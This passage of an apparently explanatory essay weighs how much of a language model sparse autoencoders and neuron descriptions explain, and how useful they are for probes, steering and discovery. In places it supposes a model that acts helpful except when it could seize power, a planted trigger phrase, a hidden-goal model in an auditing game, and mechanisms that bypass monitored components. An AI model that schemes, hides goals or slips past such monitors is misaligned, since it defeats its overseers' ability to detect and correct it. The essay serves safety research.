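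The researchers then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. That figure is a share of test passages, and the test is fairly easy because the passages on which the neuron does not fire are random text. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, the description "western American states" would score nearly as well as "Colorado", because few random passages mention any western state. To catch the mistake, the test would have to include passages about other western states, such as Utah.

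The third figure is for simulation, which tests how much of the damage from removing a neuron can be undone by putting back values predicted from its description. In the range where neurons fire strongly, this undid 73% of the repairable damage to the model's predictions. The share of all the damage is smaller. If 80% were repairable, for example, it would be 0.73 × 0.8, or 58%. Paulo and Belrose's descriptions preserved almost nothing when they tried to rewrite a layer of Pythia in words, but their test was harder. They replaced every latent in the layer at once, including on the many tokens where a latent should have been silent, while the 73% is for replacing a single neuron in the range where descriptions work best.

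The most convincing test may be one that doesn't produce a percentage. Using only the descriptions, a language model wrote text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. It seems unlikely that a description that got a neuron's main trigger wrong could do this, but one that left out a rare second trigger easily could, since the text only has to activate the main one.

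Tigges and colleagues argue that the three results fit together, because the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the better people can describe it. They attribute most of a neuron's influence to values above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so the descriptions mainly cover what it does on about 6% of tokens. That may be the right part to describe, but describing it doesn't explain everything the neuron does.

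All five authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK. The company is therefore reporting its own work on a question that affects its business. This is no reason to dismiss the results, and Goodfire has put an atlas of the neurons online for others to explore.

### Circuits made of neurons

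Independent support comes from the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked whether explaining a behaviour takes more neurons than SAE latents. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of sentences such as "The parents" and measured how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". Then they kept a small set of neurons and set every other neuron to its average value. They scored the set as follows:

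faithfulness = (preference with the set − preference with no neurons) / (preference of the whole model − preference with no neurons)

Here "no neurons" means that every neuron is set to its average. Suppose the right verb scores 4.0 points above the wrong one in the whole model, 0.5 points above it with no neurons, and 3.8 points above it with only the set. Faithfulness is then (3.8 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 3.3/3.5, or 94%.

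About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, so 200 is at most 0.04% of the total. Circuits of SAE latents that were equally faithful were no smaller.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than SAE features partly because they used an MLP's output after its second matrix, where the entries no longer correspond to neurons. Arora and colleagues found that using the neurons' own values made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap with SAEs.

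Faithfulness is measured here as a share of the model's preference between two verb forms. A score of 100% means that the neurons account for all of that preference, but it doesn't cover the rest of the model's behaviour or require anyone to understand the neurons. The connections are also much less sparse than the neurons. When the researchers started from 1,000 neurons and removed connections instead, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to get just over 80% faithfulness, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram.

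They also traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. The automatic method selected 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for saying a capital. The groups match those Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model with a cross-layer transcoder. For five of the six groups, changing the strength of the neurons changed the model's top answer as expected. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state. For most of a set of 50 such questions, changing one neuron could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

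This is good evidence that single neurons can have an understandable role in a computation. But the 23 neurons are only 9% of the circuit, and the researchers chose them for their clear descriptions. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They recommend at least comparing new dictionary methods with neurons.

### Superposition between the neurons

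Even if each neuron in a model had a single readable meaning, the model could still use superposition elsewhere, storing far more features in the residual stream than the stream has dimensions. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all write into a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, or 192 neurons per dimension. If each neuron stood for something different and wrote it along its own direction, those directions would have to overlap.

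To check the neurons themselves for superposition, researchers could use weight decomposition, the approach behind *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues. This method takes apart the model's weights instead of its activations. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simpler ones,

*W* = *W₁* + *W₂* + *W₃* + …

and looks for a sum in which only a few terms matter for any one input, so that leaving out the others hardly changes what the model does.

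Such a sum can show whether a neuron does more than one job. Suppose a neuron's input weights combine one set that detects French with another that detects recipes. Few texts require both sets, so a good decomposition should put them in separate terms. If it keeps the neuron's weights together in one term, that suggests the neuron has a single job, but doesn't prove it. A method that rewards having few active terms may combine two jobs into one term, just as an SAE can learn one latent for blue squares instead of separate latents for blue and square.

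In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects different parts of a model to need different tools. He describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects researchers to use other methods for the residual stream and to decompose the weights of attention layers. On this view, the 90% applies to one kind of component, and SAEs might still be useful for the residual stream.

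Anthropic's researchers still prefer learned features to neurons as the unit. An article in their Transformer Circuits Thread describes neurons as polysemantic, because each contributes to several features of the computation and the context determines which. Tigges and colleagues partly answer this objection by sorting a neuron's activity into modes by context, and they usually find that one mode dominates.

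The same article raises the problem of interference weights, which affects neurons as much as SAE latents because neurons also pass information through the crowded residual stream. In a space of 1,600 dimensions, two random directions have an inner product of about 1/√1,600, or 0.025. If 400 other neurons have written to the stream at equal strength, the interference in reading any one neuron's output is about √400 × 0.025, or half that output's strength. The model must handle this interference somehow, and descriptions of the individual neurons would not show how.

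### What a list of neurons leaves open

Nanda also objects that researchers could understand part of a neuron's role and still find it hard to be sure that they had missed nothing. In the Hindustan Times' version of his example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. An accurate description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL would not tell us what each of its roughly 47 billion pairs of neurons does. The current audits would not describe every neuron either. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and twice as many poles, so the 2% to 4% of poles that Goodfire doesn't yet understand would number roughly 65,000 to 130,000.

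Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Others were harsher. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on theoretical ways to understand models, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

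Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, depending on what counts as understanding a model. Researchers can know that a neuron responds to the Titanic without knowing how the model recognises the Titanic, or what happens in later layers when the neuron fires. They may be close to being able to name what most neurons respond to, but they have followed the computation from input to output for only a few behaviours, such as finding the capital of Texas, and even then only in part.

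Cammarata replies that each neuron researchers understand limits what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword, so working out the whole network may be easier than looking for one important part of it. He thinks deception, for example, probably consists of many finer mechanisms that researchers would have to find before they knew what to look for. He calls it "highly speculative" that studying neurons and their connections might be most of what interpretability needs.

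## How large a share a complete explanation needs

Some researchers want to understand a whole model well enough to rule out dangerous behaviour. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, wrote that safety requires claims such as "a model will never lie". Such a claim must hold for every input, including inputs unlike any the developers have tried, whereas machine learning results are usually averages over a known range of inputs. Olah hoped to support such claims with a complete list of the model's features, an approach called enumerative safety. He called the idea vague and highly speculative, and thought the whole research direction had a significant chance of failing.

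Others describe the goal similarly. The most demanding part of Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding is the ability to predict a network's behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants something like a precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

The main recent defence of seeking a complete explanation is Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao, first author on the GPT-4 dictionary paper, wants to "fully understand how neural networks work", though he admits that this might be impossible and that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding. He argues that behaviour alone often can't settle questions such as whether a model is scheming. He also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, and thinks a safety method is more likely to keep working if we know why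 it works.

Gao suggests two tests. One replaces a model's activations with values predicted from descriptions of its features, as Paulo and Belrose did for one layer of Pythia. The other, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies this should make no difference. In both tests, the model should perform as well as before. Gao says the strongest tests researchers can think of give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so the field has to measure progress with weaker ones.

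### Why 99% may be too little

Because loss recovered is an average over mostly ordinary text, it hardly falls when an explanation misses something rare. A dangerous behaviour might be rare, so even a score above 99% doesn't show that the unexplained part is harmless.

Suppose a model inserts a security flaw into code, affecting one token in 100,000. The original model gives the flawed token a probability of 74%, while the model running on reconstructions gives it 0.5%. The loss on that token rises by ln(0.74/0.005), or about 5 nats (the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms). The average loss rises by 5/100,000, or 0.00005 nats. The table shows how missing only this behaviour would affect the loss recovered in our earlier example, where the original loss was 2.0 and the loss with zeros was 12.0.

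| How often the behaviour occurs | Increase in average loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 1,000 | 0.005 | 99.95% |
| 1 token in 100,000 | 0.00005 | 99.9995% |
| 1 token in 10 million | 0.0000005 | 99.999995% |
| Never in the test text | 0 | 100% |

An explanation that missed only a behaviour occurring on one token in 100,000 would still score 99.95% on compute equivalent, the stricter measure. A loss recovered score of 99% leaves 0.1 nats unexplained, which is as much as an explanation would lose by missing 2,000 such behaviours.

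The last row of the table is the most worrying. A model that acted as a helpful assistant except when it had a real chance to seize power might act helpfully in every test. The explanation "it acts as a helpful assistant" would then account for everything the researchers had measured.

This argument shows only that the unexplained part could contain something dangerous. A model that misbehaves only when it has an opportunity must keep checking for one, and it may do so on many ordinary inputs. Researchers who had explained nearly everything that happens on those inputs might find the check. But a check that always comes out negative doesn't change the output, so leaving it out of the explanation doesn't lower loss recovered, and researchers relying on that measure have little reason to look for it. A flaw that someone had planted in the model, triggered by a particular phrase, would need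 even less computation. It might depend on a single rare feature, the kind SAEs most often miss.

### Errors that build up

An explanation of a long computation can also fail a little at each step. Suppose a behaviour takes 40 steps, and our description of each step is right on 95% of inputs. If the mistakes at different steps are independent, all 40 descriptions are right on only

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%

of inputs. For the whole chain to be right on 90% of inputs, each description would have to be right on about 99.7%.

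The descriptions' mistakes may not be independent, though. If they all fail on the same 5% of inputs, the chain is right on the other 95%. If each fails on a different 5%, then after 20 steps there is no input on which every description is right. So a chain whose steps are each right on 95% of inputs could be right on anywhere from 0% to 95% of them overall, and we can't tell which by testing the steps separately.

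Many contributions reach the end of the residual stream in parallel, so the steps in a model's computation need not form a chain. If 40 components each directly contributed a fortieth of the final score, and we could explain 95% of each contribution, we would have explained 95% of the total.

Later layers can also filter out small errors. Sometimes they make up for a missing component, which researchers call self-repair. This makes a model more robust to a flawed explanation but also harder to explain, because removing a component may have little effect even if the model normally relies on it. One commenter on Gao's post cited self-repair as a reason they had become less optimistic about thorough explanations.

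### Can a smaller share be enough?

Researchers could give more weight to the behaviours they worry about. If they built a test in which one token in ten came from sabotaged code, an explanation that missed the sabotage would raise the average loss by 0.5 nats instead of 0.00005, and loss recovered would fall to 95%. This works for behaviours that someone has thought of and knows how to trigger, but not for unforeseen ones, which a complete explanation should also cover.

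A worst-case measure would be the largest error on any input instead of the average error. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁶⁰¹ possible passages of 128 tokens, which is too many to test. A search can find inputs on which an explanation fails, but such inputs may exist even if the search finds none.

Another reply is that we don't need to understand the remainder if we can show that it is too small to matter. Suppose an SAE's error vector at the last layer has a length of 0.3, and an error of length 1 can change the model's preference between two tokens by at most 2 points. The error can then shift that preference by at most 0.6 points, which can't overturn a lead of 1 point. This kind of guarantee quickly becomes useless earlier in the model. If each of 20 later layers could double an error in the worst case, the limit on the shift would be about a million times larger,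 even if real errors hardly grow.

Developers could also run the explained version of the model instead of the original, so that the unexplained part would have no effect. This would currently make the model perform much worse. Using reconstructions at just one layer of GPT-4 reduces its performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. Developers would also have to trust the descriptions of the latents they kept.

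One reply is Cammarata's crossword argument, that the parts researchers understand constrain the rest. If researchers have explained every component that can directly make a model send an email, an unexplained mechanism can cause an email only by acting through those components. Researchers could then monitor those components without understanding everything upstream. But they would learn only that the model is about to send an email, not why, and a harmful email may use the same components as a harmless one. If they have explained only 99% of the direct influences, a mechanism might also bypass the components they are monitoring.

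### Explanations too large to read

A complete explanation may also be too large for anyone to use. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million live latents. A 20-word description of each would add up to 240 million words, which would take about eight years of full-time work to read at 250 words a minute. Those descriptions would cover only one layer and leave out the connections between latents.

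The commenter who raised self-repair argued that full human understanding is unattainable because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. A person could look up only the details relevant to a given question, but to be certain of the answer, they would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which means considering all the detail again. This argument seems right for claims that a model will never do something. It is less of a problem for explaining what the model did on one occasion, since a graph for a single prompt leaves out everything that was inactive.

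Olah hopes that features are organised in a way that makes them understandable, as a clear structure can make a large database understandable. For example, some language models have neurons for a particular word in a particular language. A thousand words in 50 languages would make 50,000 features, but we could describe them all with 1,000 word labels, 50 language labels and one rule for combining them. In the image models that he and others studied, the connections between features followed similar patterns. If most of a model were organised this way, a complete explanation could be far shorter than a list of its parts.

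Olah also considers having AI systems do the reading, and thinks there is a significant chance this will be very important. He would still prefer an explanation that people can follow, partly because it isn't clear that we should trust one AI system to check the safety of another.

A third option is to train models that are easier to explain. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. Gao compares it with circuits that his group found in specially trained sparse models. These circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that building new models instead of interpreting existing ones complicates the comparison, and that randomly chosen parts of these models are much harder to interpret than the circuits. He thinks this kind of work could eventually produce an interpretable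 version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

### Description length

We can judge an explanation by its size as well as its accuracy. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes measuring size by description length, the number of bits needed to send the explanation to someone else. Among explanations that are accurate enough, we should prefer the shortest.

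Suppose we want to send a friend the activations of a language model. We first send the SAE's decoder, and then, for each token, we send the numbers of the active latents and their strengths. Identifying one latent out of *D* takes log₂ *D* bits. If each strength takes *B* bits and *L* latents are active, a token costs at most about

*L* × (*B* + log₂ *D*) bits

A published GPT-2 dictionary has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on a typical token. If each active latent takes 14.6 bits to identify and 7 bits for its strength, describing the activation takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly would take 768 × 7, or 5,376 bits. The comparison slightly favours the SAE, because its reconstructions explain only 93% of the variance.

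Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible passage of 128 tokens. They calculate that it needs 13,993 bits per token, but this seems to be a mistake. Identifying the passage takes about 1,999 bits and recording the latent's strength takes 7, so their formula gives 2,006. Multiplying the two numbers instead of adding them gives 13,993. The SAE's description is still the shortest of the three, but by a much smaller margin.

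The bits needed to send the dictionary can matter more than either figure. Suppose we memorised a billion activations and gave each its own latent. Identifying one would take only 30 bits, so the formula would give 37 bits per token, far fewer than for the SAE. But we would also have to send a billion directions at 5,376 bits each, which adds 5,376 bits per token, so the total is more than if we sent the activations directly. The SAE's decoder, spread over the same billion tokens, adds about 0.13 bits per token. Ayonrinde and colleagues include the decoder in their definition but neglect it when there is a lot of data, which makes sense only if the dictionary doesn't grow with the data.

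Description length can also help to decide whether a dictionary should split features. Suppose an activation can contain A, B, both or neither, and that A and B are each present 10% of the time. A dictionary could have one latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The second option always has fewer active latents on average, so sparsity alone would favour it, as it did for the blue squares. But if we count the bits needed to say which latents are on, the better choice depends on how often A and B occur together:

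| How often A and B occur together | Average active latents: two-latent / three-latent dictionary | Bits: two-latent / three-latent dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.94 / 0.95 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.69 |

The separate latent for "both" is worth having only when the combination is common.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. When many latents were active at once, each represented a small patch of a digit. When very few were active, the latents looked like whole digits memorised from the data. The SAE with the shortest description had an intermediate number of active latents, and its latents looked like pen strokes, which a person would probably also choose as the parts of a digit.

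A short description can be unreadable, as a compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition, independent additivity: we must be able to understand each latent separately and combine the results. With this condition, description length is a good way to choose between dictionaries, but it doesn't determine how accurate an explanation has to be. We have to set the permitted error first, and a description can be short because it leaves out rare behaviour.

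### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judged explanations of a model by whether they could help to prove something about it. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a strong guarantee with a short proof.

Researchers trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one attention head and no MLP, and the models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. They found that the models attend about 3.4 times as strongly to each number as to the number one below it, and then copy the number they attend to.

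There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so one can prove how accurate a model is by trying them all. One can shorten the proof by trying only inputs with at most three different numbers and showing mathematically that if the model gets the relevant ones right, it must also get the others right. Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Wherever the explanation doesn't cover what part of the model does, the proof has to assume that part does whatever would make the model perform worst.

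| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Calculations needed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Try only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the account of attention and copying | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also replace two of the model's matrices with simple approximations | 61.0% | 2 million |

Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, and some gave almost none; in one case the guaranteed accuracy was 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was stronger for models that the explanation fitted better. This is evidence that the method measures the quality of an explanation and not just the ingenuity of the proof.

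Gross and colleagues' main difficulty was with small errors that have no known pattern. Suppose 40 errors each have 5% of the length of the signal. If they point in random directions, their combined length is about √40 × 5%, or 32% of the signal's. If they all point the same way, it is 200%. Unless we can explain why the errors don't line up, a proof has to assume that they do. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in a one-layer model, when they separately approximated each of the matrices that produce the attention pattern. Their limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up.

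A guarantee about average accuracy doesn't rule out rare behaviour either. An accuracy of at least 95.3% still allows mistakes on nearly 800,000 of the 17 million inputs, and the proof doesn't establish what the model does on them. To show that a model never does something, a proof would have to cover every input on which the model might do it.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a model's mechanisms, and cites later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) that uses the method. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the original project, has since concentrated on estimates instead of proofs. When making an estimate, researchers can assume that errors are unrelated unless there is evidence that they aren't. The estimate therefore doesn't have to allow for the worst case, but it can be wrong.

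### A complete explanation of 32 numbers

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented models with 8 to 1,408 parameters as test cases for full understanding. ARC treats an explanation of a model as an estimate of how well it performs, derived from its weights rather than from running it on examples. One way to judge such an estimate is to compare it with random testing. If a model is right 95% of the time, a test on 1,000 random inputs typically comes within about 0.7 percentage points of its true accuracy. A good explanation should come at least as close with the same amount of computation.

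ARC uses a stricter standard for a complete explanation. It adds up the surprise in every fact the explanation relies on, plus any surprise that remains about the model's performance after the explanation. ARC measures surprise in bits, and a fact that had a one in two chance of being true counts as one bit. The explanation is complete if the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that went into training the model.

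ARC's simplest worked example is a model with 10 parameters that finds the position of the smaller of two numbers. The explanation relies on 14 simple facts about the signs and sizes of the weights, which count as 14 bits, and on four comparisons between coefficients, which add 4 bits. It also relies on two pairs of coefficients being equal to within about one part in 2,000, which adds 22 bits. The total is 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the amount of selection during training. The explanation predicts an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

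The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Its researchers also put substantial effort into understanding a 432-parameter model that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out approximately what 5 of its 16 neurons do, and used the same idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the original model's other neurons have too many strong connections for this approach, and the approximations become less accurate as the neurons become more complex. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate that model's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as random testing does.

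ARC's standard is much stricter than most uses of SAEs require, and ARC's researchers no longer focus on meeting it. They are more interested in estimating the probability of events too rare to show up in tests, a problem that averages do not solve. They doubt that "interpretability" is the right word for this, since an algorithm could produce such an estimate without anyone understanding the model.

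### Stated targets

No researcher seems to have published a percentage at which a language model would count as fully explained. Bricken and colleagues asked for a "significant portion" of a layer. Gao wants substitutions that don't degrade performance, but doesn't say how much loss would be acceptable. ARC's standard is numerical, but it limits surprise rather than setting a share of the model to be explained.

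The closest thing to a target comes from an online discussion of how much of a model's loss researchers should explain. One participant argued that they would have to explain 100% of the loss on all possible inputs to detect a superintelligent model that was only pretending to be helpful. Another thought that explaining 99.9% on data like the model's training data would probably be enough to understand almost everything interesting the model had learned, provided that researchers had also checked the explanation against the model's actual mechanisms, but conceded that the missing 0.1% could still be fatal. In our example, that 0.1% would leave room for 200 behaviours like the sabotaged code.

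## Success measured by usefulness

A rival standard counts SAEs as a success if they help with some task more than simpler methods do, whatever share of the model they explain. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out this standard in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and had found designs with less reconstruction error at a given sparsity. But perfect reconstruction seemed out of reach, and nobody knew what a lower error meant for what an SAE could do.

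The Google DeepMind team now recommends starting from a goal that matters for safety and choosing a "proxy task", an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards it. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently during tests, a proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a model that already shows it. The team would also judge attempts to reverse-engineer whole models by what they achieve on tasks.

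Nanda has also suggested a share, though only as a rule of thumb. According to Robert Wiblin's notes on a July 2025 interview with Nanda, identifying, 90% of the time, 90% of the concepts a model is using should help us manage, as long as other techniques fill the gaps. If we identified none the rest of the time, we would identify 81% of all the concepts used. That is far too low to show that a model never does something, but here interpretability is only one of several safeguards.

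### Linear probes

Suppose a company wants a warning whenever someone asks its model for help in doing harm. It could search an SAE's dictionary for a suitable latent. It could also collect some harmful and harmless requests, save the model's activations on them, and train a linear probe to tell the two apart. The probe learns a list of weights *w* and an offset *c*, and estimates the probability that a request with activation *x* is harmful as

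*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *c*))

An SAE's encoder also computes *w* · *x* + *c* for each latent, before applying a ReLU. Labelled examples determine the probe's direction, while the latent's direction comes from learning to reconstruct activations. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) therefore treat an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet.

Probes are also smaller than SAEs and cost little to train. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so a probe has 3,585 parameters, while an SAE with 131,072 latents has about 940 million. *Methodological disaster zone* estimates that the training compute for the first Gemma Scope dictionaries would cost $210,000 to $350,000, and notes that one can often train thousands of small supervised models for less than the cost of one large SAE. Anyone can download the Gemma Scope dictionaries for free, so this cost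 matters mainly for models that don't have a dictionary yet.

With plenty of labelled examples, we should expect the ordinary probe to do better on requests similar to those examples, because an SAE can't add information that the activation lacks. An SAE is more likely to help when the requests differ from the examples. If all the harmful examples are commands and many of the harmless ones are questions, an ordinary probe may partly learn to detect question marks. A probe that can use only a few latents, each with a clear meaning, might be less likely to learn such accidental patterns.

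### Detecting harmful requests

Lewis Smith, who had criticised the strong feature hypothesis, tested this idea with Rajamanoharan and other colleagues at Google DeepMind and published the results in March 2025. They trained probes on 4,046 requests to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 requests from other sources. Some of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to trick a model into complying. Some of the harmless ones quoted a harmful request but asked only for something innocent, such as its word count. The test requests used different tricks from the training requests.

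The researchers scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored about 0.999 even on the new kinds of request. A single SAE latent did much worse and couldn't fit even the training examples. Probes that used about 20 latents fitted the training examples and did well on similar requests. But they did distinctly worse on the new kinds, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

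They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. For the Gemma Scope SAE, this lowered the AUC by 0.002 on familiar kinds of request and by 0.048 on new kinds. On the new kinds, the share of pairs that the probe ranked wrongly rose from about one in 1,000 to about one in 20. The SAE had left out information about harmful intent, which a test on familiar requests alone would hardly have shown.

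The latents may have done badly because harmful intent is not a simple combination of the model's own concepts, or because the SAE failed to learn the right ones. Smith and colleagues were left unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data, but they gave SAE research a lower priority because other groups had also reported negative results.

### Over a hundred classification tasks

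A single task might happen to suit probes, so in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with ordinary methods on 113 datasets. The tasks included deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player and recognising happy tweets.

The researchers imagined a practitioner who has five ordinary methods, picks whichever does best on validation data, and applies it to test data. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the practitioner's test scores improved. This avoids crediting SAEs with wins that one could identify only after seeing the test results. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce or when one class was rare. They also did not beat logistic regression,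 the standard way of training a linear probe, when some labels were wrong.

They also did worse on average when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, a latent for "living room" detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, this fell to 0.64, because the latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

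A weak baseline can make SAEs look more useful than they are. An SAE probe that used only the last token of each text beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probe could use each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text, but the ordinary probes were still limited to the last token. Once the researchers added a baseline probe that could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, describes a pattern in which promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

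The results also suggest that explaining more of the activations doesn't necessarily make an SAE more useful. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Probes based on the newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The newer designs reconstructed activations better at a given sparsity, so *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness.

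### Steering

Researchers have also hoped to use SAEs for steering, or changing a model's activations to push its output towards some concept. In 2024, Anthropic amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in a chatbot, which then kept mentioning the bridge.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with other ways of doing this. At each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, they took 500 concepts from the descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. A language model then rated the steered responses from 0 to 2 on how well they included the concept, how well they followed the user's instruction and how fluent they were. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

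score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. A model that just repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" therefore scores zero, even if it rates highly for including the concept.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning, or training the model further on suitable examples. SAEs did worse than both, and worse than difference-in-means, a very simple method that takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and adds the result to the model's activations.

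Jørgensen and Hansen replied in 2026 that SAEs had done badly partly because of how researchers labelled and chose the latents. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for latents that fired on posts with the tag but not on others. They discarded latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output much and kept the 50 best matches. They then tested each match at 20 steering strengths, generating 20 responses at each. Steering with latents chosen this way came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a low-compute form of finetuning, but still did worse than prompting.

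Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that a comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train models to follow instructions. This unfairness matters if we want to know whether a latent represents a concept, but not if we only want a particular output, such as a poem about baseball.

The reply makes a good case that bad labels had hidden some useful latents. But its method needs labelled data, so it loses the SAE's main advantage over a probe. It also keeps only concepts for which the dictionary has a good latent, and someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may not find a good latent for it.

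Other work also finds that the choice of latents matters. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that fire when a concept appears in the input from latents that make the model write about it. The second kind steers much better. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour isn't the best strategy, and that latents whose directions resemble a probe's tend to steer about equally well. Each latent also needs its own steering strength, which researchers usually find by trial and error. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, used the closeness of a latent's direction to those of other latents to partly predict how hard it would be to steer, though this worked less well in deep layers.

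### Finding unknown concepts

In all these tests, someone had already named the concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that nobody has specified. We can train a probe only when we know what to label, as we do for harmful intent. If we want to find out what makes a headline popular, we don't yet have a concept to label.

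Peng and colleagues describe a study that used an SAE to investigate why some headlines get more engagement than others. The researchers trained the SAE on numerical representations of headlines, picked out the latents that best predicted how many readers engaged with each headline, and had a language model describe them. They used the descriptions as hypotheses, such as that headlines about protests get more engagement. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from simpler methods, including asking a language model for ideas, and human raters found them more helpful.

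An unreliable latent can still be useful for this purpose. Suppose that 10% of headlines are about protests, that readers click on these 20% of the time and on others 10% of the time, and that a latent fires on a random half of the protest headlines. Although the latent misses the other half, the headlines it fires on have a click rate of 20%, compared with about 10.5% for the rest, so the difference is still obvious. Once we have the hypothesis that protest headlines get more clicks, we can label the headlines ourselves and test it without the SAE.

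According to Google DeepMind, two researchers who were using SAEs to study why language models make things up stumbled on latents that seemed to fire on the name of a person or thing only if the model could recall facts about it, or only if it couldn't. By changing these latents, they could make the model invent facts instead of saying it didn't know, or say it didn't know the answer to a simple question. They could have trained a probe for the same distinction, but only after thinking of it, and they got the idea from the SAE.

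It is less clear what SAEs added in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. Researchers finetuned a model to have a hidden goal, and SAEs helped others who didn't know the goal to discover it. But Google DeepMind points out that the auditors had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. In a real audit, there may be no such documents.

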